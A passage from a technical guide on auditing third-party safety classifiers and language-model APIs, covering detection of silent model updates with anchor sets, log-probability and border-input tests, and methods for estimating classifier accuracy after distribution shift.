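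HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark from Stanford, adds new models over time and keeps the Perspective scores of the models already on it, so its rankings compare scores from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, with the least toxic model ranked first, although its text had not changed. No other model moved more than five places.

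The same mistake can make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity. Rescoring the same text with Perspective a few months later gave 23.6%. A researcher who compared fresh scores for a new technique with the published 33.2% would have credited the new technique with almost ten points of improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

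According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore anything. Jigsaw won't help users migrate directly to another tool, and it stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They queried the API between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and stored the time of each query, because Perspective returns no version identifier. The archive contains record identifiers instead of texts, so users must match the scores to the original datasets. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those 14 weeks, the archive mixes scores from two models. Two German datasets appear twice, once as a mirror copy. If the team scored the copies on different days, comparing their scores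 would be a small check for retraining.

The archive gives developers of a replacement a fixed baseline, but it can't provide Perspective's score for a text that isn't in it.

### Building an anchor set

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If its scores change, the maintainers should rescore everything. Auditors can do the same with an anchor set, a fixed set of inputs they resend at every audit.

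If the API returns only labels, most anchors should lie near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and retraining lowers every score by 0.03. If 200 anchors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about six would change label. If they were spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, about 60 would. An auditor who can't see scores can find anchors near the threshold by editing a flagged text a little at a time until the flag disappears.

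If the API returns scores, any anchor can reveal a change, though a score close to 0 or 1 may change too little to show after rounding. Anchors near the threshold are still useful, because a provider can change the threshold for the API's own flag without changing the scores.

However, borderline items exaggerate how much a change matters. In the example, 30% of them change label, but very little live traffic scores between 0.50 and 0.53. The auditor should also include a random sample of ordinary inputs and some clear cases. A fall from 0.98 to 0.40 on an obvious threat matters more than 60 changed labels near the threshold. Anchors should also be short. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so abuse at the end of a long anchor would not have affected the score.

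Scores can vary even when the model hasn't changed. A language model's output depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, and successive requests may go to different hardware. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities of its possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages.

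The auditor therefore has to measure the ordinary variation first, by sending each anchor several times. Say that an anchor's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the auditor averages five of them at each audit. The standard error of the difference between two audits is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.006$$

so a fall of 0.02 is about three standard errors. For one anchor, that is good evidence of a change. With 200 anchors, about one audit in four would contain a movement that large by chance, so the auditor should test all the anchors together. Five queries in the same minute may also reach the same server, or the provider may return a stored copy of the first answer. Repeats on different days give a more realistic measure of the variation.

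Some classifiers return exactly the same score every time they are given the same input. For these, one query per anchor is enough, and even a change in the last decimal place is evidence that something on the provider's side has changed.

The auditor should save the complete response to every query, including unrounded scores, flags, errors and any version string, along with the time and the exact text sent. Perspective, for example, returned one score for a whole text and others for passages within it. RealToxicityPrompts used the whole-text score, while HELM used the score of the first passage, so a score recorded only as "toxicity 0.6" is ambiguous. Saving the version string also lets the auditor distinguish announced changes from silent ones, in which the anchors' scores change but the string doesn't.

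### Tests for language-model APIs

The earliest method for measuring such changes, from Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2022, was for prediction APIs in general, before most of them ran on large language models. Chauvin and colleagues report that it found significant shifts in a third of the APIs tested. Early methods of this kind compare performance on labelled data, for example through the confusion matrix, which counts how often the API gives each answer for each correct label. Suppose an auditor has 500 harmful and 500 harmless anchors:

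| | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 440 | 20 | 92% |
| New model | 415 | 15 | 90% |

Accuracy falls by two points because the new model flags fewer items, both harmful and harmless. The confusion matrix shows 25 more missed harmful items and five fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold might restore much of the lost accuracy.

Newer tests for language models work without labels and need far fewer queries. They matter here because many safety classifiers are language models with a policy in the prompt.

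In log-probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues propose, the auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. After $N$ queries on each of two dates, the statistic is the average change over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

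where $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ on that date. (If a response doesn't list a token, the auditor uses the lowest log-probability in that response.) To check $S$ against chance, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two dates, as in the MMD test.

A single-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it affects even answers unrelated to the update's purpose. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five open models and 58 altered versions of each, sending ten queries to the original and ten to the altered version. The method distinguished them with an average AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the single-letter method's clearest advantage is its lower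 cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year, while asking the algebra questions every hour costs $332.

They then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, so they set a strict rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were to models with public weights, whose users might expect to know what they are getting. No provider has confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

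None of the 37 were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI changed nothing. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' typical probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would miss most of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the model's answers, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The test relies on border inputs, prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely token, an ordinary prompt gets the same first token every time, while a border input gets sometimes one of the two and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model's weights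 is enough to make one of them clearly more likely.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. On most commercial APIs this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Every later check sends each of the five three times and calculates the total variation distance between the stored answers and the new ones:

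$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|\hat p_{\text{old}}(v)-\hat p_{\text{new}}(v)\right|$$

where $\hat p(v)$ is the share of answers that are $v$. With evenly split ties and an unchanged model, TV averages about 0.25, because three answers can't match a 50–50 split. If the ties break and each prompt now always gets one of its two old answers, TV is 0.5. The chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%.

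On altered open models, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only answers cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. None of the 37 earlier suspected changes had confirmation this strong.

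A deployer that buys access through a reseller has a related problem, since the reseller may serve a cheaper model than it advertises. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick from a list, such as a colour or a number, because different models have different favourites. The auditor asks each of five such questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official API. A chi-squared test for each question gives a p-value $p_j$, and the Cauchy combination test merges them:

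$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005, whereas the ordinary average is 0.4. Combining p-values this way is useful because often only some of the questions distinguish a given pair of models.

Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairings of 16 models and detected nearly all complete substitutions. They didn't test small updates to the same model. Changes to settings or hidden instructions can also produce a positive result, and an auditor can't distinguish these from a substitution using the test alone.

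| Test | What the API must return | Queries per check | Stored reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 10 in the laboratory, 24 in the field | The same number |
| Border inputs | First word of the answer | 15 | 250 answers, plus the search for inputs |
| Multiple-choice questions | The answer | 250 | 5,000 answers |

All of these tests are weaker if only some requests go to the changed model. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If 16% of queries reach a changed model, the average score moves 16% as much as in a full replacement, and detecting the change takes about 39 times as many queries. The auditor may do better by looking for anchors whose scores have begun to jump between two values.

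### What carries over to an API that returns one score

The statistic $S$ works for a classifier API with anchors in place of tokens. The auditor converts each score to log-odds, so that a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.51, and averages the absolute changes over all anchors. A language model queried with "x" can return 20 log-probabilities, while this API returns one number per query, so the auditor needs more inputs to get as much information. An API that returns a score for each of 13 categories is closer to the language-model case.

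Because scores may vary from day to day, the auditor should shuffle whole days between "before" and "after", and not individual queries. This requires at least four days on each side. There are 70 ways to divide eight days into two groups of four, and swapping the groups doesn't change $S$, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. Three days on each side can't give less than 10%. With 50 anchors sent once a day, the minimum is 200 queries before the suspected change and 200 after it. (An auditor who repeats the test every week also has to allow for the accumulation of false alarms described in the previous section.)

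For an API that returns only labels, the equivalent of a border input is a text that the classifier sometimes flags and sometimes doesn't. A guard model may do this when it gives its two label words almost equal probability. If such a text starts getting the same label every time, the model has probably changed. A classifier that always gives the same text the same label has no such texts, so the auditor has to rely on many anchors just above and below the threshold.

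If the classifier is a language model and the deployer writes its prompt, and the provider returns log-probabilities, the deployer can send "x" and use log-probability tracking without changes. This checks the model without the policy prompt, so the deployer should also keep the prompt under version control.

None of these tests measures accuracy. A significant $S$ could come from new graphics chips, a better model or a worse one, so the auditor needs labelled anchors to find out whether the classifier's error rates have changed.

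### When the classifier depends on another model

Some safety classifiers are small models that take another language model's embeddings as input. If the provider upgrades the language model but not the classifier, the embeddings may no longer mean what they did when the classifier was trained. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied this risk by training a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings from Alibaba's Qwen models and then adding artificial noise to the embeddings. The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

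Sahoo and colleagues conclude that small updates can silently break a classifier, but they never compared two real versions of a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise they added to embeddings was also larger than they suggest. They say a noise level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1°, but their formula adds random noise at that level to each of 896 dimensions. The noise therefore has a total length of about $0.02\sqrt{896}$, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which turns the embedding by about 31°.

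They also report that AUC collapsed when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain because their classifier is linear. Adding the same vector to every input shifts all the log-odds equally, so the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays almost unchanged. The experiment may not have followed the published formula.

The fall in confidence would also be easier to notice than "only 14%" suggests. With 1,000 inputs before and after the update, the standard error of the difference in mean confidence is at most about 0.011, so the fall of 0.12 is more than ten standard errors. A deployer that tests for shifts would detect this one. It couldn't tell from confidence alone that the classifier had become useless, but testing the classifier on a few hundred labelled anchors would show this immediately.

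### Did the model or the inputs cause the fall?

Suppose a classifier's accuracy was 92% on last year's test set and is 84% on this year's, and half of each set is harmful. The auditor knows from the anchors that the provider has replaced the model. The new model's accuracy on last year's test set is 90%.

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92% | Unknown |
| New model | 90% | 84% |

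The natural reading is that the model accounts for two of the eight points and the inputs for six:

$$92-84 = \underbrace{(92-90)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(90-84)}_{\text{inputs}}$$

This calculation changes the model first and the inputs second. The reverse order is equally valid, but it requires the old model's accuracy on the new inputs, $x$. In that order, the inputs account for $92-x$ points and the model for $x-84$.

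| Old model on new inputs ($x$) | Due to inputs | Due to model |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | −2 |
| 86% | 6 | 2 |
| 88% | 4 | 4 |

The two orders agree only if $x$ is 86%, which means the new model is two points worse on both sets. If $x$ is 88%, the update reduced performance twice as much on current inputs as on the old test set, and going back to the old model would recover half of the loss. If $x$ is 82%, the update improved performance on current inputs, and going back would reduce it. Once the old model is gone, the auditor can't find out which case is true. For example, after Perspective closes, nobody will be able to find out how it would have scored comments from 2027.

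Both parts are also uncertain. Suppose each test set has 1,000 items, the two models disagree on 60 of the old items, and the old model is right on 40 of those. A paired comparison then gives a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points for the model's part. The part due to inputs can't be paired, and its interval is wider, from 3.1 to 8.9 points. That part also includes any change in how the annotators applied the policy. If the provider trained the new model on the old test set, the 90% is too high, and the calculation attributes some of the model's errors to the inputs.

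An auditor who still has access to the old model can measure $x$ directly. If the provider offers dated snapshots, the auditor can do this until the provider withdraws the old one, so the best time to send new inputs to the old model is when the provider announces that it will retire that model.

If the provider gives no notice, a deployer can often estimate $x$ from its logs. Daily anchors show when the model changed, and the logs from the week before contain the old model's answers to that week's inputs. The deployer has people label a sample from that week and a sample from the week after. Users rarely change much in two weeks, so a sudden difference in accuracy comes mostly from the model. If accuracy was 88% in the last week of the old model and 84% in the first week of the new one, the update lowered accuracy by about four points, and the other four points were lost gradually over the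 preceding year. Deployers who delete their logs after a few days can't make this comparison, and external auditors can make it only if they have been sending fresh inputs to the API all along.

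## Can accuracy be followed when few or no new labels arrive?

Between audits, a deployer gets new inputs and scores every day but few or no new labels. Several methods estimate accuracy from the inputs and scores alone. Each works only if a particular relationship between inputs and labels has stayed the same. The deployer can't confirm that without labels, so choosing a method means guessing what kind of shift has happened.

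### Why every estimate needs an assumption

In the running example, the classifier flags 2.88% of requests. Suppose that share rises to 4.64%. All three of these situations would produce the rise:

| | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Flags | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 3% | 90% | 2% | 4,640 | 58% | 300 |
| More false alarms | 1% | 90% | 3.8% | 4,640 | 19% | 100 |
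| More harmful requests in new wording | 5% | 55% | 2% | 4,640 | 59% | 2,260 |

There can't be more false alarms than flags, so the deployer knows from the flag rate that at most 4,640 harmless requests were flagged. The flag rate sets no such limit on misses.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that no single method of estimating accuracy without new labels works for every kind of shift. Even if the deployer knows everything about the old inputs and their labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels, it can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if its assumptions fix the probability that each new input is harmful. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as building that classifier.

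Their proof includes a case in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the error rates differ. The same is true of the running example. Under label shift, recall and the false positive rate do not change, so prevalence is 3% and precision is 58%. Under the simplest form of covariate shift, flagged and unflagged requests are each as likely to be harmful as before, so precision is still 31% and prevalence is only about 1.5%.

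Covariate shift is also a weaker assumption than it sounds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies the related problem of learning a classifier for new inputs from old labels. In one of its examples, the old and new inputs are almost indistinguishable when compared as sets, but no input occurs in both, and every old input is harmless while every new one is harmful. Covariate shift still holds, because no input's label has changed. Real messages rarely recur word for word either, so a deployer needs the stronger assumption that similar texts have similar labels.

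Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift doesn't guarantee success even if the deployer adds one of two further assumptions: that old and new inputs look alike, or that some simple classifier does well on both. (Those two together are enough, with or without covariate shift.)

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a method can still be accurate when its assumption roughly holds. They apply only when the deployer has no labels from the new traffic. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled inputs provably help a learner, although the samples have to be large.

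Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect solution to calibrating scores after a shift, estimating prevalence, or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. A deployer that can't recalibrate without new labels therefore can't expect to estimate accuracy reliably without them.

| Method | What must have stayed the same | What the deployer needs |
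|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift estimation | Recall and the false positive rate | Old labels, new flags |
| Importance weighting | The correct labels for each kind of input | Old labels, old and new inputs |
| Average thresholded confidence | How errors relate to low confidence | Old labels, old and new scores |
| Disagreement | How often two classifiers make the same mistake | Both classifiers' answers to the new inputs |

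An external auditor can't use any of these to follow accuracy on somebody else's platform, because all four need that platform's recent traffic.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. If pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray, this is label shift, and the classifier's error rates haven't changed. The flag rate $q$ then depends only on the new prevalence $\pi$:

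$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For the rise in flags above, this gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.0464-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = 0.03$$

so prevalence is 3% and precision is 0.9 × 0.03/0.0464, or 58%.

Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. For two classes, it is the Rogan–Gladen formula from earlier, with the classifier in place of the judge. Moreo traces it to a 2008 method called "adjusted classify and count". With more classes, the deployer solves a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix.

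The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate and badly calibrated, as long as its recall differs from its false positive rate. But if the two are close, small errors in either one change the estimate a lot. Small errors also matter more when prevalence is low. Suppose the deployer knows only that the false positive rate is between 1.9% and 2.1%, as it would after labelling 500 flagged requests. If 4.64% of requests are flagged, the estimated prevalence is between 2.9% and 3.1%. If prevalence falls to 0.1%, so that only 2.09% are flagged, the estimate is between just below zero and 0.2%. The method therefore works well for measuring a surge in harmful requests but poorly for measuring a decline.

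*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter confidence regions for the estimates, but they rest on the same assumption. Black-box shift estimation cannot reveal a drop in recall, because it assumes recall has not changed. If prevalence had risen to 5% and recall had fallen to 55%, the deployer would still estimate prevalence at 3% and believe that the classifier caught 90% of harmful requests.

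A deployer who can see the classifier's scores can partly check for label shift, where prevalence changes but nothing else does. In the running example, 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 400 of the 99,000 harmless ones score above 0.9. If prevalence has tripled under label shift, about 2,190 of the 4,640 flagged requests should score above 0.9. If the classifier is instead raising more false alarms, and they score like the old ones, only about 1,360 should. A count of 1,400 would therefore be strong evidence against label shift, but a count of 2,190 wouldn't prove it, since the new false alarms could have unusually high scores.

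In 2002, Saerens and colleagues published another method for label shift, which uses calibrated scores instead of flags. The deployer guesses the prevalence, corrects every score by Bayes' rule, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Moreo writes that this method is known to work extremely well. It did not help in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested a detector of alignment failures in AI systems on a range of benchmarks. In that test, fitting the threshold to ten labelled items gave most of the improvement that the best possible threshold would have given. The benchmarks probably differ in much more than prevalence, which would explain why correcting for prevalence alone failed.

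### Reweighting old labels

Under covariate shift, the deployer can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to inputs that have become more common. The weight of input $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and the weighted recall is the total weight of the harmful inputs that the classifier flagged, divided by the total weight of all harmful inputs.

Suppose the deployer has 200 labelled harmful requests from before it opened in Brazil. The classifier caught 171 of the 190 in English and 6 of the 10 in Portuguese. Portuguese has since grown from 5% of traffic to 50%, so each Portuguese request gets a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10, and each English one gets 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. The weighted recall is

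$$\frac{171\times0.53+6\times10}{190\times0.53+10\times10} \approx 75\%$$

compared with 88.5% without weights. The estimate is correct if the classifier does as well on today's Portuguese requests as on the earlier ones.

But half of the estimate comes from only ten Portuguese requests, of which the classifier caught six. An exact 95% interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so even if recall in English is exactly 90%, overall recall could be anywhere from 58% to 89%. If the old sample contained no Portuguese requests, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

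Most shifts are less tidy than a change of language, so the deployer has to estimate the weights. The usual way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, as in the tests for input shift. If it gives input $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of being new, and the deployer trained it on $n_{\text{old}}$ old and $n_{\text{new}}$ new inputs, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}\times\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

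For text, this classifier usually works on embeddings. If it is so accurate that it recognises every old input as old, all the weights are close to zero and the old labels provide no information about the new traffic.

Reweighting the old data can also make results worse. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with the same old labelled data and the same new unlabelled inputs. In the first, training on the reweighted data produces a nearly perfect classifier, while training without weights produces one that is always wrong. In the second, the results are reversed because the correct labels have flipped in the region the new inputs come from. A deployer estimating accuracy after a policy change faces the same risk, since reweighting gives the most influence to old labels that may no longer be correct.

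Real shifts can also have several causes at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers systems in which the population changes while faults corrupt the data, and warns that a method that accounts for only one of these can estimate performance wrongly. For a chatbot, this might happen if it launches in a new market in the same week that a logging error cuts long messages short.

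If the shift is gradual, the deployer can carry the old labels forward in small steps. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) does this with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Matching each batch of inputs to the next forms a chain from the labelled inputs to today's traffic. The method also estimates its own uncertainty and picks the inputs whose labels would reduce it most. It is poorly suited to a sudden change, such as a new slang term that spreads in a weekend, because it relies on small differences between batches.

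### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a classifier's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence on new inputs equals its accuracy on them. Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy that needs no new labels, but it is too high when the classifier is overconfident. The general-purpose models in Hu's benchmark were 94% confident on average and right 74% of the time, so the estimate would have been 20 points too high.

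The same approach can estimate precision and recall. With a calibrated probability $p_i$ for each request, the expected number of correct flags is the sum of $p_i$ over the flagged requests, and the expected number of harmful requests is the sum over all of them:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} p_i}$$

In the running example, the raw scores add up to about 2,270 for the flagged requests and 5,850 for all requests. A deployer that treated the scores as probabilities would therefore estimate a recall of 39% instead of 90%.

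Recalibrating on old labels corrects the classifier's confidence scores for old traffic, but Garg and colleagues point out that models calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on data from a new source. For example, if users find a wording that the classifier confidently misjudges, its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't treat confidence as a probability. The deployer finds the confidence level $t$ below which the share of old inputs equals the classifier's error rate on them, and then takes the share of new inputs below $t$ as the new error rate:

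$$\widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = \text{share of new inputs with confidence below } t$$

In the running example, 2.08% of labels are wrong, so the deployer sets the threshold $t$ where 2.08% of old requests fall below it. If 3% of new requests fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 97%. Some labels below $t$ are right and some above it are wrong, but on old traffic these two groups are the same size, so they cancel out. The estimate is correct if they are also the same size on new traffic.

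ATC uses only the order of the confidence values, so equal overconfidence on all inputs doesn't make its estimate less accurate. For a classifier with two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC against older methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. For all methods that use confidence, they first applied temperature scaling on old data.

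| | Toxic comments | Product reviews | Photos, familiar kinds | Photos, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Importance weighting | 10.8 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Disagreement of two models | 16.7 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.5 |

The photo columns come from a dataset of 17 classes of living things. "New kinds" means that the classes stayed the same but contained different species or breeds from the ones in training. Every method did far worse there, which is discouraging for safety classifiers, because new kinds of harm within an existing category are what deployers most want to notice. (The importance weights in this comparison used only the classifier's confidence, so embeddings might have done better.)

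ATC was the best method on Civil Comments, which is the source of the toxic comments and the closest of these datasets to a deployer's task. But an average error of seven points is too large to be useful when harm is rare. In the running example, none of the three shifts changes accuracy by more than half a point, though one cuts recall from 90% to 61%.

ATC also fails to count confident misses as errors. In the earlier example of 500 harmful requests in an unfamiliar code, recall falls to 60%, but ATC counts all 500 as correctly labelled and its accuracy estimate stays at 97.9%.

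*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses class imbalance. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. A single correction for both can make confidence right on average but wrong for each class. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class, combines several measures of confidence, and estimates recall and precision as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues report that it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They tested it only on images, and the corrections still come from old labels.

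### Comparing two classifiers

Disagreement between classifiers is another possible sign of error. Garg and colleagues tested a version in which a developer trains the same model twice on the same data with different random settings. The share of new inputs on which the two models disagree is the estimate of the error rate. This works if the models' combined outputs are calibrated on the new inputs, which is again hard to know without labels. On Civil Comments, the estimate was off by 16.7 points, more than that of any other method in the comparison.

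An API customer can't train a second copy of the provider's model, but it can send its traffic to another provider's classifier. If the two classifiers disagree about a request, one must be wrong under the deployer's policy. So if they disagree on 4% of requests, their error rates add up to at least 4%, and at least one has an error rate of 2% or more. This holds for any kind of shift, but it gives only a lower limit, because the customer can't tell requests that both classifiers get wrong from requests that both get right. The studies of judges found that separately developed language models often share errors.

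*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines disagreement with thresholding. The method merges the classifier's predictions with those of a second model and measures how strongly the merged prediction supports the classifier's label. The estimated error rate is the share of inputs whose support falls below a threshold. A second model helps if it can interpret inputs that the first can't, such as a new code word, but not if neither model can interpret them.

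### Raising an alarm from a trickle of labels

Most deployers do get some labels eventually, from reviewers, appeals or a small daily sample. Leong credits Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) with using sequential tests on such labels to track a deployed model's risk, which is its average loss. Their test ignores shifts that do little damage. The deployer sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and raises an alarm when

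$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper confidence limit on the old loss and $L_t$ is a lower limit on the current loss. If $L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, the deployer can check after every label without accumulating false alarms.

A deployer that knows the lowest precision it can accept can use a betting test instead. Suppose precision is normally 31% and the deployer wants an alarm if it falls below 20%. Each day people label a random sample of flagged requests. The capital grows by a fifth for each wrong flag and shrinks by four-fifths for each correct one. The bet is fair at a precision of 20% and unfavourable above it, so raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 keeps the same 5% limit on false alarms as before. If prevalence falls to 0.1% on the day the test starts, precision drops to 4% and the capital reaches 20 after about 30 labels. If precision falls only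 to 25%, it is still above the threshold and the capital keeps shrinking.

Tracking misses takes more labels, but far fewer than estimating recall. Normally, about 0.1% of unflagged requests are harmful. Suppose the deployer tolerates 0.2%, and the coded requests from the earlier example raise the rate to 0.6%. With a stake suited to that rise, each miss multiplies the capital by about three and each harmless request reduces it by 0.4%. The test raises an alarm after about 1,100 labels on average, while estimating recall to within four points takes 20,000.

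Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate it, as long as neither a request's chance of being labeled nor the time labeling takes depends on what the label will be. Appeals don't meet this condition because they come mostly from people whose posts were harmless. A review queue can also fail to meet it. If reviewers settle obvious cases in an hour and doubtful ones in two weeks, obvious cases will be overrepresented among the labels that have arrived by any given day.

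### Prediction sets and abstention

Conformal prediction uses labelled inputs to decide when the classifier is too unsure to act alone. For each labelled input, the deployer calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With $n$ labelled inputs and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores. For 999 inputs and an allowed error rate of 10%, it is the 900th smallest.

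For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.6, the set contains "harmful" when the API's score is 0.4 or more and "harmless" when it is 0.6 or less. When the API's score is between 0.4 and 0.6, the set contains both labels, so the system abstains and sends the input to a person. It also abstains when the set is empty, which can happen if $\hat q$ is below 0.5.

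If the new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is. This share is called coverage. The guarantee means little when only 1% of requests are harmful, because a set that always contains only "harmless" has 99% coverage. The deployer can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class. The cut-off for the harmful class is the 180th smallest nonconformity score among 199 randomly sampled harmful requests. Then at least 90% of harmful requests get a set that includes "harmful", and at most 10% can pass as harmless without review.

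The coverage guarantee no longer holds when inputs shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested cut-offs from old data on classifiers of images and human movements. Importance weights raised coverage for many classes, and using a separate cut-off for each class helped the worst-covered ones, but neither method kept every class near its target under real shifts.

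The conformal version of importance weighting replaces the ordinary ranking with a weighted one, in which old inputs that resemble the new traffic count more. Leong tried it on the four safety classifiers from the shift-detection experiments, using a logistic regression on each classifier's internal embeddings to set weights between 0.1 and 10. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so all 300 old prompts got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because equal weights have the same effect as no weights, the correction did almost nothing. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it by 1.5 points.

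A common check, the effective sample size $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, would have missed the failure. It drops when a few inputs carry most of the weight, so analysts usually take a high value as a good sign. Here it was 300 out of 300 because the weights were all about equal, which meant they made no useful correction.

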